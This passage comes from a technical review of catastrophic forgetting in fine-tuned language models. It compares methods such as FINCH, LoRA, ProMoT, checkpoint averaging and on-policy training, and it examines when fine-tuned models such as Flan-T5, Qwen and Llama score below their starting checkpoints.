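where $\bar L_i$ is a running average of the loss and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant for stability. When the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the rate rises fourfold, unless it reaches the maximum first. A standard schedule does roughly the opposite, since after a short warm-up it uses its highest rates while the loss is still high.

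Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on the invented authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician, with both models. The six average scores fell by a total of 61.9 points after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 after FINCH. FINCH also preserved truthfulness better. After Qwen learned about the invented authors, its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points with FINCH and 13.9 with ordinary fine-tuning. The model's stated confidence still became less accurate with FINCH, but less so than with ordinary fine-tuning.

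The experimental results are stronger than the theory behind them. The theory gives a worst-case limit for plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW. Summed over a whole run, the limit also grows with the number of steps, so it does not guarantee that the final model will forget little.

FINCH might reduce format specialization, because it slows training early, when models learn the new format. But a model trained only on the answers "positive" and "negative" could still learn to give them to everything, only more slowly. None of the three datasets tests this.

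Other methods give less weight to tokens with a low predicted probability. These methods can prevent forgetting by keeping the model from learning the new material. One of them, STM, kept Qwen's general scores intact but raised its accuracy on the new facts only from 53.5% to 53.8%.

### Training fewer weights with LoRA

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, so researchers expected it to cause less forgetting. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), by Dan Biderman and colleagues, found that it often does, but that it also learns less of the new task. After training on programming instructions, a model scored 0.509 on general tests with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning. After training on mathematics instructions, however, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning, scoring 0.567 against 0.559.

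Kalajdzievski studied how closely learning and forgetting are linked. He trained Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA ranks from 8 to 256, either on general instructions or on news articles published after the model's release. He measured forgetting $L_f$ as drift from the original model's predictions on Wikipedia text. It rose almost linearly as the fine-tuning loss $L_{ft}$ fell:

$$
L_f\approx s-c\,L_{ft}
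$$

The slope $c$ was 1.73 for the instructions and 1.06 for the news, so each drop of 0.1 in the fine-tuning loss came with a rise in forgetting of about 0.17 and 0.11, respectively. The linear fit explained about 95% of the variation, whatever the rank. Models fine-tuned at lower ranks forgot less mainly because they had learned less.

He also fitted forgetting to the number of trained parameters $P$ and update steps $N$:

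$$
L_f(P,N)=C-K\left[\left(\frac{a}{P}\right)^{\alpha}+\left(\frac{b}{N}\right)^{\beta}\right]^{\rho}
$$

All the constants are positive, so training more parameters or taking more steps shrinks the bracketed term, and forgetting rises towards the ceiling $C$. Kalajdzievski concludes that neither early stopping nor training fewer parameters can avoid forgetting at a given level of target performance.

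Even the smallest adapters, at rank 8, made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The original model refused 32 of 50, but it refused only 24 after training on news and 16 after training on instructions.

However, the law describes experiments that lasted 260 steps and varied only the rank, the number of steps and the dataset. FINCH achieved about the same target accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning with much less forgetting, so the link between target accuracy and forgetting is not the same for all training methods.

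*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports the view that LoRA forgets less partly because it learns less. It compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on BERT-base, a small encoder-only model, over a sequence of language tasks. Average forgetting was 19.9 percentage points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But the fully fine-tuned model finished with higher average accuracy, 64.5% against 59.5%, so LoRA must have learned the tasks much less well initially.

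A low-rank update can still have a large effect, because it can make a large change in a single direction. Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard (2024) analysed a simplified transformer in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* and found signs that forgetting begins abruptly as the LoRA update grows. Whether the model forgot also depended on its depth.

Orthogonal LoRA (O-LoRA, 2023) controls the direction of the update. It was designed for sequences of tasks, and its developers tested it on T5. Each task gets its own adapter $A_tB_t$. The earlier adapters stay frozen, and an extra term in the loss penalizes overlap with them:

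$$
\lambda\sum_{i<t}\left\|A_i^{\top}A_t\right\|^2
$$

The penalty is zero when the new adapter's directions are perpendicular to those of all the earlier ones. Computing it requires the old adapters but none of the old examples. It protects Flan-T5's original abilities less well, because instruction tuning changed all the weights and left no adapter to compare with the new one. For the first new task, there are no earlier adapters, so the penalty is zero and the method is ordinary LoRA.

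If an application can identify which requests belong to the target task, it can turn on the LoRA adapter only for those requests and avoid forgetting altogether. The methods in this section matter mainly when one set of weights has to handle every request.

### Storing the answer format in a prompt

ProMoT, the method that Wang and colleagues designed against format specialization, trains in two stages:

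1. It freezes the model and trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. Because the prompt has little capacity, it should learn mostly the answer format.
2. It freezes the prompt and trains the model with the prompt still attached. The model no longer needs to learn the format and can concentrate on the task.

Afterwards, the developer keeps the prompt for the target task and removes it for all others.

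On the true/false entailment task, the 13-billion-parameter mT5 scored 92.8% with ProMoT and 92.1% with ordinary fine-tuning. With ProMoT, the trivia score stayed at 17.6 instead of collapsing. The summarising score rose from 6.4 to 7.0, but the English-to-German translation score fell from 4.0 to 2.0.

ProMoT helped more when the model was trained on English-to-French translation. With four worked examples in the prompt, the model's English-to-German score rose from 8.8 to 15.6, whereas ordinary training cut it to 0.2. The model apparently learned something general about translation without learning to answer only in French. However, its summarising score with one example fell from 6.4 to 1.5, so ProMoT does not remove all forgetting.

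The prompt had to be trained before the model. When Wang and colleagues trained both together on the entailment task, the trivia score fell to 0.8. Using a fixed random prompt or adding a worked example to each training input did no better. These comparisons support their explanation that the prompt has to encode the format before the model's weights change.

ProMoT adds a training stage, and the application must know when to attach the soft prompt. If it does, a developer could also skip the second stage and use the prompt alone, leaving the model unchanged. The prompt alone scored 91.3% on the entailment task, 1.5 points below ProMoT, but it was 8 points behind on OpenbookQA, the multiple-choice science test. ProMoT is more useful when the target task requires changes to the model's weights, or when those changes might help with related tasks.

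### Averaging with the starting checkpoint

The plain weighted average that Abro and Tahir tried as a repair combines the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

$$
\theta_{\text{average}}=\beta\,\theta_{\text{start}}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}
$$

In the two-weight example, training moved the model from (1, 0) to (2, 1). Averaging the two gives (1.5, 0.5), where the loss on task A is 0.5, down from 2 before training, and the loss on task B is 0.125, compared with 0.5 after training. The average keeps three quarters of the improvement on task A, with only a quarter of the damage to task B. This happens because both losses are quadratic and each is lowest at one end of the path. In a real network, the loss between two sets of weights can change quite differently.

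Kleiman and colleagues propose SFA, which averages the current weights with those of the starting checkpoint at regular intervals during training, then continues training from the result. It needs one stored copy of the weights and no extra passes through the model. With plain gradient descent, averaging after every step is equivalent to an L2 penalty with an adjusted learning rate.

They tested the method on Llama 2 7B as it learned law after mathematics. These are accuracies in percent on GSM8K and on CaseHOLD, a test of legal reasoning:

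| Training on law | Mathematics | Law |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 21 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0 | 64 |
| One average at the end, equal weights | 0.2 | 61 |
| One average at the end, 75% starting weights | 10 | 55 |
| Four averages during training, equal weights | 46 | 53 |
| Rehearsal, 10% mathematics | 49 | 46 |

Averaging four times preserved all the mathematics but lost about a quarter of the gain in law. The single averages preserved little. The comparison is not quite fair, because halving the change four times pulls the model back much more strongly than halving it once. When Kleiman and colleagues matched the total strength on Qwen3-1.7B, both approaches had the same mathematics score, and repeated averaging scored 2 points higher on law.

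The strength of the averaging is adjustable. At the highest setting reported for Qwen, the mathematics score ended only 0.4 points below its starting level, while the law score still rose by 46 points. In a sequence of four classification tasks with the same model, averaging scored 78.4%, rehearsal 78.8% and the two combined 79.8%, so averaging can supplement rehearsal as well as replace it.

In Prashant and colleagues' comparison, averaging caused more forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning in both models, and Llama's instruction-following score fell by 50 points. The way they chose the settings may explain this puzzling result. Keeping a high target score after averaging may have required a fine-tuned model much further from its starting point. They don't report that model's scores before averaging, so this is a guess. Still, the result is a reason to test an averaged model before relying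 on it.

Kleiman and colleagues also trained the 3- and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0 on a series of writing and question-answering tasks, but only to measure forgetting. After 2,000 steps on other tasks, the smaller model's loss on text simplification was of the same order as the loss of a model never trained on that task. They tested averaging on decoder-only language models and image classifiers, so it is unknown whether averaging would have reduced T0's forgetting.

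### Training on the model's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers written by people or by another model. In on-policy training, the current model writes the answers. For example, in the reinforcement learning (RL) method GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely.

Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The target tasks were following checkable instructions, general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. This table shows the gain on each target task and the average loss on the others, in points:

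| Model | Target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | RL: gain | RL: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
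| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

RL caused almost no forgetting in five of the six cases, though supervised training taught instruction following better. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and software tool use. They tried dozens of settings for each method, so a badly chosen learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

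RL seems to cause less forgetting because the model learns from its own current outputs. RL often includes a KL penalty towards the starting checkpoint, but Chen and colleagues found that removing it made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues removed the part of RL that lowers the probability of wrong answers, so that the model learned only from its own correct answers, and it still forgot little. A method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

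Shenfeld and colleagues explain this with the KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a question with "4" 30% of the time, "four" 10% of the time and wrongly the other 60% of the time. Keeping only its correct answers gives a target of 75% "4" and 25% "four". The KL divergence of this target from the model's original predictions is $\log(1/0.4)=0.92$, the lowest possible for any target that is always correct. If the training data always use "four", the divergence is $\log(1/0.1)=2.30$. Both targets are equally accurate, but the model's predictions must change more to match the second.

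If this explanation is right, supervised training on suitable answers should work as well as RL. In their small image network, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels that required the least change, and supervised training on those labels forgot even less than RL. They also found that supervised training on an RL-trained model's outputs achieved the same balance as RL.

A simple form of self-distillation is to collect correct answers from the starting checkpoint once and train on those. Chen and colleagues found that this still caused a lot of forgetting, although the KL argument suggests it should cause little. When they had the Qwen models write new answers before each pass through the data, forgetting was mild or absent, and target accuracy was similar to that of supervised training or higher. Training on a fixed set of answers may cause forgetting because the model learns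 those particular answers too closely instead of the full range it would normally give. Chen and colleagues also found that KL divergence did not always track forgetting in their experiments, so the KL explanation is incomplete.

On-policy training has two limitations for a model like Flan-T5. First, it works only if the model sometimes produces a correct answer. Flan-T5-Base solved only 3.1% of Reynolds's equations before training, so most of its attempts would have taught it nothing. Second, many classification tasks accept only one exact label. If "positive" is the only correct answer, the model's own correct answers are identical to the supervised data, and no alternative target would change the model less. The large benefits in these studies may therefore not carry over to the narrow tasks that cause the worst format specialization.

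### What each method needs

Of these methods, only rehearsal was tested on instruction-tuned models from the T5 family, although ProMoT and orthogonal LoRA were tested on T5-family models that were only pretrained.

| Method | Old data | Starting checkpoint during training | Extra memory | Language models in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | Yes, or generated substitutes | No | Stored examples | Flan-T5, T0 and others |
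| L2 penalty | No | Yes | One copy of the weights | Qwen3, Llama 3 |
| EWC | Yes, to compute the Fisher weights | Yes | Two numbers per weight | None (small image networks only) |
| KL penalty | No, but it needs some text | Yes, to make predictions | One copy of the model | Llama 3.2 |
| Lower learning rate or FINCH | No | No | Almost none | Qwen3, Llama 3 |
| LoRA | No | Yes, as the frozen weights | A small adapter | BERT, Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen3 |
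| Orthogonal LoRA | No | Yes, as the frozen weights | One adapter per task | T5 (pretrained) |
| ProMoT | No | Only in the first stage | A soft prompt | mT5, T5 1.1 (both pretrained) |
| Averaging during training | No | Yes | One copy of the weights | Llama 2, Qwen3, Pythia |
| On-policy training | No | Only with a KL penalty | Newly written answers | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 |

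## When is a fine-tuned model worse than the same model left alone?

A developer may accept losses on other tasks in exchange for better performance on the target task. More surprisingly, a fine-tuned model can score below its starting checkpoint on the target task itself, or on questions so similar that users would expect the same skill. In that case, the developer would have done better to skip the training.

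Tang and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0% on mathematics questions that also required a specific format, but the fine-tuned model failed to follow the required format. An application that can use only correctly formatted answers would gain little from such a model.

### Flan-T5 on similar arithmetic problems

Flan-T5 provides one borderline case. The GSM8K training by Fu and colleagues improved every size at GSM8K itself, but the results on three similar collections of arithmetic problems were mixed. These are the accuracies in percent before and after training:

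| Flan-T5 size | MultiArith | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (250 million) | 7.0 → 29.7 | 4.2 → 20.9 | 3.8 → 14.2 |
| Large (760 million) | 13.0 → 38.5 | 10.1 → 23.8 | 6.8 → 20.4 |
| XL (3 billion) | 24.0 → 42.3 | 20.7 → 28.4 | 17.7 → 23.8 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 51.7 → 63.0 | 36.5 → 37.6 | 39.7 → 35.6 |

XXL lost 4.1 points on SVAMP, or about 20 of the 500 test questions. If a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so chance could explain the drop. But the drop fits the trend on ASDiv, where the gain shrank from 16.7 points for the smallest model to 1.1 for XXL, which started with the highest score.

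Fu and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the best average on validation questions from these three collections, which should have made a drop less likely. Choosing by GSM8K validation accuracy instead would have raised XL's score by 2.6 points on GSM8K and lowered it by 1.8 points on the other collections. A developer who picks the checkpoint that does best on the target data may therefore lose more accuracy on similar problems.

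Wrong training answers are an unlikely cause, because Fu and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the correct result. XXL may have learned from long solutions to add steps that simple problems don't need, but this is a guess. According to *PORT* (2024), GSM8K's own solutions average 4.57 steps, whereas SVAMP problems usually need only one or two.

*PORT* also reports a similar but weaker result for Falcon2-11B. Training the model on GSM8K raised its accuracy on that benchmark from 54.7% to 55.4% but lowered its accuracy on AQuA, a harder set of word problems, from 31.5% to 30.7%. That drop amounts to two questions, so it is not evidence of harm.

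### Flan-T5 usually improves at its target task

There are few clear cases of Flan-T5 scoring lower on the target task after fine-tuning than it did zero-shot, and most published results show improvement. In *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models*, Cadeddu, Chessa and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort short texts by which of 16 United Nations development goals they concern. After one pass through the data with LoRA, F1, a score that penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, rose from 43.4 to 90.5 for Flan-T5 Base and from 74.8 to 90.9 for XXL.

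Training Flan-T5 on little data does not necessarily make it worse either. *Enhancing PLM Performance on Labour Market Tasks via Instruction-based Finetuning and Prompt-tuning* (2023) describes training Flan-T5 on a few examples to classify skills, occupations and the relations between them. F1 rose from 44.5 without training to between 50.4 and 51.6, depending on the number of examples.

Researchers have little reason to publish a specialist that is worse than the original, so failures may be more common than these results suggest.

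### Losses in newer models

The evidence of harm is stronger for newer models. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow-FT*, trained 13 models on 2,000 highly rated examples from a general instruction dataset, most of them released instruction-tuned versions. They tested mathematics, programming, and knowledge and reasoning, on 19 benchmarks in all. These are averages over the three groups for eight of the models:

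| Starting checkpoint | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 51.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Yi-Coder 9B | 43.5 | 39.4 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68.0 | 67.4 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 74.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.8 | 56.2 | 55.7 |
| Falcon3 10B | 57.0 | 58.2 | 62.0 |

Wu and colleagues average the results of the two training methods. On this average, Qwen3-4B fell from 68.0 to 65.7 and Llama 3.1 8B rose from 54.8 to 56.0. Seven of the 13 models got worse and six got better, though four of the changes were smaller than half a point.

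The average for Qwen3-4B also combines uneven losses. After LoRA training, its accuracy on one code-execution test fell from 41.8% to 13.1%, while its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell only from 77.9% to 76.4%. Full fine-tuning on the same data slightly raised the code-execution score. The large drop on one test looks more like a change in how the model answers than a general loss of programming skill.

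General instruction data have no single target task, so the researchers' domain experiments are closer to the question here. They trained two models with LoRA on programming data (Code-Z1) or on mathematics data (LIMO and OpenR1-Math), then tested them in the same domain:

| Training data | Benchmarks | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Z1 | Three for programming | 72.7 → 67.4 | 50.9 → 41.5 |
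| LIMO | Seven for mathematics | 74.5 → 72.6 | 56.8 → 54.2 |
| OpenR1-Math | Seven for mathematics | 74.5 → 72.1 | 56.8 → 54.6 |

All six averages fell, and Llama's programming average fell the most. Its largest programming drop was on HumanEval+, from 63.4% to 48.2%. On HumanEval, which checks the same programs with far fewer test cases, its score fell from 71.3% to 64.6%. The fine-tuned model apparently wrote more programs that worked in simple cases but failed in unusual ones.

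Ruan, Du and colleagues (2026) report even larger losses in *GIFT*. They trained four instruction-tuned models with LoRA on 2,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of solved mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 16.8% to 8.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 41.3% to 21.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. With 256 examples per update, one pass through the data takes only about eight updates.

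The test settings probably made this loss look worse. Ruan and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1.0, which means choosing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, and each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error that ruins the solution. The model then gets 82% of solutions right. If fine-tuning raises that chance to 0.3%, the model gets only 55% right. A model that always takes the most probable token might be unaffected by such a small shift. Ruan and colleagues mention that this kind of sampling amplifies the damage.

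The same researchers got a result similar to the SVAMP one on medical questions. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam dataset, raised its score on new MedMCQA questions from 57.4% to 57.9%. But its score fell from 55.2% to 50.0% on MedQA, another set of medical exam questions, and from 75.1% to 64.0% on the medical part of MMLU.

Losses can also be largest in subjects close to the target domain. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) tested Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, after training it on the mathematics dataset LIMO. Scores fell by 11.97% in engineering, 5.7% in physics, 0.89% in mathematics and 0.26% in history. Engineering and physics questions often require calculation, so the training may have disrupted how the model works through such problems.

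### Training answers worse than the model's own

Fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the training answers, so it can make a good model worse if those answers are poor. Random mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If 85% of the labels for one type of question are right and the rest are scattered among other options, a model that fits the data perfectly still gives the right label the highest probability. If most of the labels are wrong in the same way, the model learns to repeat that mistake.

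Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, tested the effect of answer quality by training models on the same 20,480 mathematics questions with different solutions. One set consisted of human-written solutions of mixed quality, some with missing steps. The other came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and included only solutions with the correct final answer. These are the accuracies on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

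| Pretrained model | Before | After human-written solutions | After checked model-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8 | 74.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8 | 72.5 | 77.4 |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7 | 45.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning on the human-written solutions made all three models worse at the subject the solutions were meant to teach. The questions were identical, so this is good evidence that the answers matter. But the solutions differed in more than correctness, since the model-written ones were also more complete and probably more uniform in style. The models were pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show how much an instruction-tuned model would lose. Ruan and colleagues used an older version of the collection that the human-written solutions came from, so poor answers are a plausible cause of the large losses they found.

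*Can I understand what I create?* (2024) describes fine-tuning several instruction-tuned models on GSM8K solutions from different sources. Each model did best after training on its own solutions, and solutions from a more accurate model did not always help more. The three open models improved even after training on their own wrong solutions. Familiar wording may therefore matter as much as correctness, at least when the model already knows much of the task.

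### Too few examples or too little training

A model can also get worse at first and improve later. *Through the Valley* (2025) describes training instruction-tuned models on long chains of thought. After 8,000 examples, a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell from 50% to 45%. With 32,000 examples, the Qwen model reached 66%. The paper's explanation is that models first copy the length of the new answers and only later learn to reason well at that length.

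Ren and colleagues saw the same dip and recovery in pretrained models. They also found that repeated passes through a small dataset can work better than one pass through a larger one. With 640 updates in each case, Qwen3-14B scored 61.7% on a 2024 mathematics competition after eight passes through 2,500 examples, but 48.0% after one pass through 20,000. When a model seems to have had too few examples, the problem can therefore be too few passes through them. Wu and colleagues used about 61 updates and Ruan and colleagues about eight, so both may have stopped during the dip.

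More training does not always help. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, training on the human-written solutions produced little or no recovery, and the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every benchmark, including mathematics. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that accuracy on factual questions peaked at 240 training examples and often declined with more, especially when the examples concerned facts the model barely knew. Long reasoning and factual recall seem to need very different amounts of training.

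### Tasks the model already does well

Instruction tuning may already have taught a model most of what the target data contain. Fine-tuning then has little to add, so even slight damage leaves the model worse off. This would explain why Wu and colleagues saw large gains when they trained vision-language models on 10,000 questions about charts, with the same LoRA rank and learning rate as in the domain experiments. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B rose from 22.1% to 74.4% on ChartQA, a chart-reading benchmark, and Gemma 3 12B rose from 37.4% to 53.5%. Both models started with low scores and had much more to gain than Qwen3-8B did in mathematics.

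If instruction tuning already covered a task, a model has less to gain from fine-tuning on it, but that coverage does not itself cause a loss. Flan-T5's instruction-tuning data already include GSM8K and MultiNLI, the entailment dataset that Reynolds used, and Flan-T5 improved when researchers trained it on either one alone. Ruan and colleagues' results also count against coverage as a simple explanation for the loss. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, which was built for mathematics, lost about a quarter of its score, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started at the same average and lost almost half.

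### A clash of answer style or prompt

Companies train instruction-tuned models to answer in a particular way, often with the reasoning spelled out. Fine-tuning on only short answers can undo this. In *InstructReplay*, researchers taught three instruction-tuned models facts using question–answer pairs whose answers averaged about 30 tokens, compared with about 340 for the original models' answers to general instructions. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shortened most also tended to lose the most accuracy at following instructions (rank correlation 0.77). The damage was concentrated in tests that required written answers and was much less visible on MMLU, which the researchers scored by comparing the probabilities of the answer options.

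These were general tests, but the same thing could happen on a target task. If a model solves arithmetic problems by writing out the steps, training it only on final answers removes the method that made it accurate. Answers that are too long can also lower a model's score. In their main experiments, Wu and colleagues cut off training examples and test answers at 4,096 tokens. A model that had learned to write long solutions might reach that limit before giving its answer, and score zero on a question it could have solved.

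Wu and colleagues provide some evidence that their training data conflicted with how the models already responded. At the start of training, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B had a 22.6% higher loss on the new examples than its pretrained version, and its gradient was 3.25 times as large. It therefore assigned lower probability to the training answers and changed more in response to them. When the researchers instead trained the pretrained version and transferred the weight changes to the instruction-tuned one, most of the drop in performance disappeared, so the data can't be the only cause.

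There is less evidence about prompts, because few researchers change only the prompt template. The closest evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, whose Flan-T5 XL model lost the ability to use worked examples after they trained it without them. The form of the training prompts can therefore determine which prompts still work afterwards, even on the target task. A fine-tuned model that does badly with an ordinary instruction might do much better with the exact wording used in training.

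### Would better training settings remove the loss?

One objection to these results is that the researchers trained too aggressively. Wu and colleagues used a single learning rate, 0.0002, in their domain experiments, and Ruan and colleagues used the same rate in all their main experiments. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares LoRA with nine of its variants and finds that different methods work best at different rates, so a fixed rate can make one method look worse than it is.

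Too high a learning rate can damage the target skill. Ren and colleagues doubled their usual rate to 0.0001, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes, after which even mathematics accuracy declined. It did not decline after 16 passes at their usual rate, which they gradually lowered during training. A high LoRA rank may add to the problem. Wu and colleagues tried ranks from 4 to 512 on Llama 3.2 1B, with four learning rates at each. Higher ranks gave worse results even at the best of those rates, although they tried none below 0.00005.

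The studies most favourable to low learning rates used tasks on which the models had plenty of room to improve. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) taught models medical calculations and product classification, which they chose because existing models do them badly. Full fine-tuning at a rate of 0.000001 preserved general abilities much better than higher rates did, usually with similar accuracy on the target task. However, a rate that suits full fine-tuning may work poorly for LoRA. At 0.000001, three models averaged 53% on the medical calculations after full fine-tuning and 18% with LoRA.

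*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows the same benefit in a mathematics experiment. These are scores in percent for one model trained at two rates:

| | 2024 competition | 2025 competition | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 11.3 | 8.8 | 73.9 |
| Learning rate 0.00002 | 22.1 | 23.0 | 54.4 |
| Learning rate 0.000005 | 21.3 | 22.5 | 68.9 |

The lower rate prevented most of the loss in instruction following, and it scored less than a point below the higher rate on each competition. But both rates improved the target skill, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when training makes that skill worse.

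A low enough learning rate can always prevent a loss, since a rate of zero leaves the model unchanged. The objection holds only if some rate prevents the loss while still improving the model on the target task. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) finds that lowering the rate sometimes limits the damage only by making the model learn less from the new data. Wu and colleagues chose the settings for their general-data experiments by searching over several options, and all three Qwen3 models still got worse. That search may have suited their own method better than direct fine-tuning, so the result isn't conclusive.

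Aggressive training settings probably explain part of the largest losses, especially the halved scores in Ruan and colleagues' experiments. But these settings are unlikely to explain all of the losses, because Ren and colleagues used the same settings to train on good and bad solutions, and only training on the bad ones lowered mathematics scores. A direct test would repeat the programming and mathematics experiments over a wide range of learning rates, with enough updates at each rate.

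### A check list before and after training

1. **Test the starting checkpoint properly.** Use a full instruction that lists the permitted answers, then add a few worked examples, and keep the best prompt. Cadeddu and colleagues' results show why both matter. Phi-3-mini, a small instruction-tuned model, had an F1 of 59.8 with a zero-shot prompt and 63.5 after fine-tuning, so training seemed to help. Without any training, it reached 85.1 when the prompt contained the five most similar training examples.
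2. **Repeat the same tests after training.** Include the exact prompt format of the training data, and keep the sampling settings the same. Allow enough space for long answers.
3. **Test a shifted version of the target task.** It should need the same skill but come from another source, as SVAMP does for GSM8K and MedQA for MedMCQA. If users' requests will vary, choose the checkpoint on validation questions from such a source.
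4. **Read some of the answers that became wrong.** Invalid labels, missing steps and unfinished solutions point to a problem of style or length. Well-formed answers with repeated mistakes are a reason to inspect the training labels.
5. **Change one thing at a time.** Try a lower learning rate, then cleaner answers or correct answers written by the starting checkpoint. With long reasoning data, also try more passes.
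6. **Keep the starting checkpoint as a candidate.** If no fine-tuned version clearly beats it on both the target task and the shifted version, use the original with its best prompt.

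## Is it better to start from the instruction-tuned model or from the pretrained one?

A developer who is unhappy with a fine-tuned Flan-T5 could instead fine-tune LM-adapted T5, the pretrained model it was built from, on the same task. Direct comparisons on T5 mostly favour Flan-T5, but instruction tuning has drawbacks that may make the pretrained model a better starting point for some tasks.

### Flan-T5 against T5 on the same data

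Longpre and colleagues compared fine-tuned T5, fine-tuned Flan-T5, and Flan-T5 without further fine-tuning on each task. The held-in tasks included science exams, yes/no questions and entailment. The five held-out tasks were two entailment datasets (WANLI and MedNLI), questions about passages containing negation (CondaQA), questions about medical research (PubMedQA) and a sentence-similarity test (CxC).

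In both groups, the fine-tuned Flan-T5 matched or beat the fine-tuned T5. It also learned all five held-out tasks in fewer steps and peaked at higher accuracy. On some tasks, usually those with little training data, even Flan-T5 without further fine-tuning beat the fine-tuned T5. The runs were long enough that short training can't explain T5's lower scores, but they all used the same learning rate, and another might have suited T5 better.

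Fu and colleagues made the same comparison on GSM8K. These are validation accuracies in percent before and after training:

| Size | T5 | Flan-T5 | Flan-T5's final lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 1.8 → 14.2 | 3.0 → 15.2 | 1.0 |
| 760 million | 0.9 → 16.2 | 6.9 → 21.8 | 5.6 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 → 20.6 | 13.5 → 23.8 | 3.2 |

T5 gained more at every size because it started near zero, but it always finished behind Flan-T5. Fu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning brings out abilities that a pretrained model has but doesn't fully show. The validation set has only 500 questions, so the standard error of Flan-T5's lead at each size is roughly 2.5 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. Only the lead at 760 million parameters is clearly larger than chance would produce.

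### How overlapping tasks help Flan-T5

Flan-T5's instruction data included GSM8K, so in this comparison Flan-T5, unlike T5, had already been trained on the target task. The same is true of Longpre and colleagues' held-in tasks.

The held-out tasks used by Longpre and colleagues are a better test, but only the datasets were kept out of Flan-T5's instruction data, not the kinds of task. Before it saw WANLI or MedNLI, Flan-T5 had already been trained on several other entailment datasets, including ANLI, RTE and MultiNLI, while T5 had to learn entailment from the target data alone. Part of Flan-T5's lead may therefore come from extra labelled examples of a similar task rather than from a general gain in its ability to learn.

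That is still an advantage for a developer whose task resembles one in the Flan collection. It is weaker evidence about an unusual task, such as sorting a factory's error codes into categories that no public dataset uses. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training T5 on the same entailment datasets without instructions and then fine-tuning both models on MedNLI.

### When the pretrained model learns faster

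In *Multi-Task Transfer Matters During Instruction-Tuning*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) used less familiar target tasks and reached the opposite conclusion. They instruction-tuned LM-adapted T5-Large for about 300,000 steps on 619 English tasks from the Super-Natural Instructions collection. They then trained a separate LoRA adapter, on up to 40 examples, for each of 93 tasks from 11 categories left out of that training. Adapters on the pretrained model learned faster and reached higher scores than adapters on the instruction-tuned one, even when the instruction-tuned model also had worked examples in its prompts.

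Mueller and colleagues call this catastrophic forgetting of general knowledge from pretraining. Its severity depended on the details of the instruction tuning:

- **Examples per task.** Models trained on at most 10 examples of each task, 6,190 in all, adapted to new tasks better than models trained on up to 5,000 of each, about 1.5 million in all.
- **Pretraining text.** Adding one step on C4, the web text from T5's pretraining, after every three steps of instruction tuning greatly reduced the forgetting.
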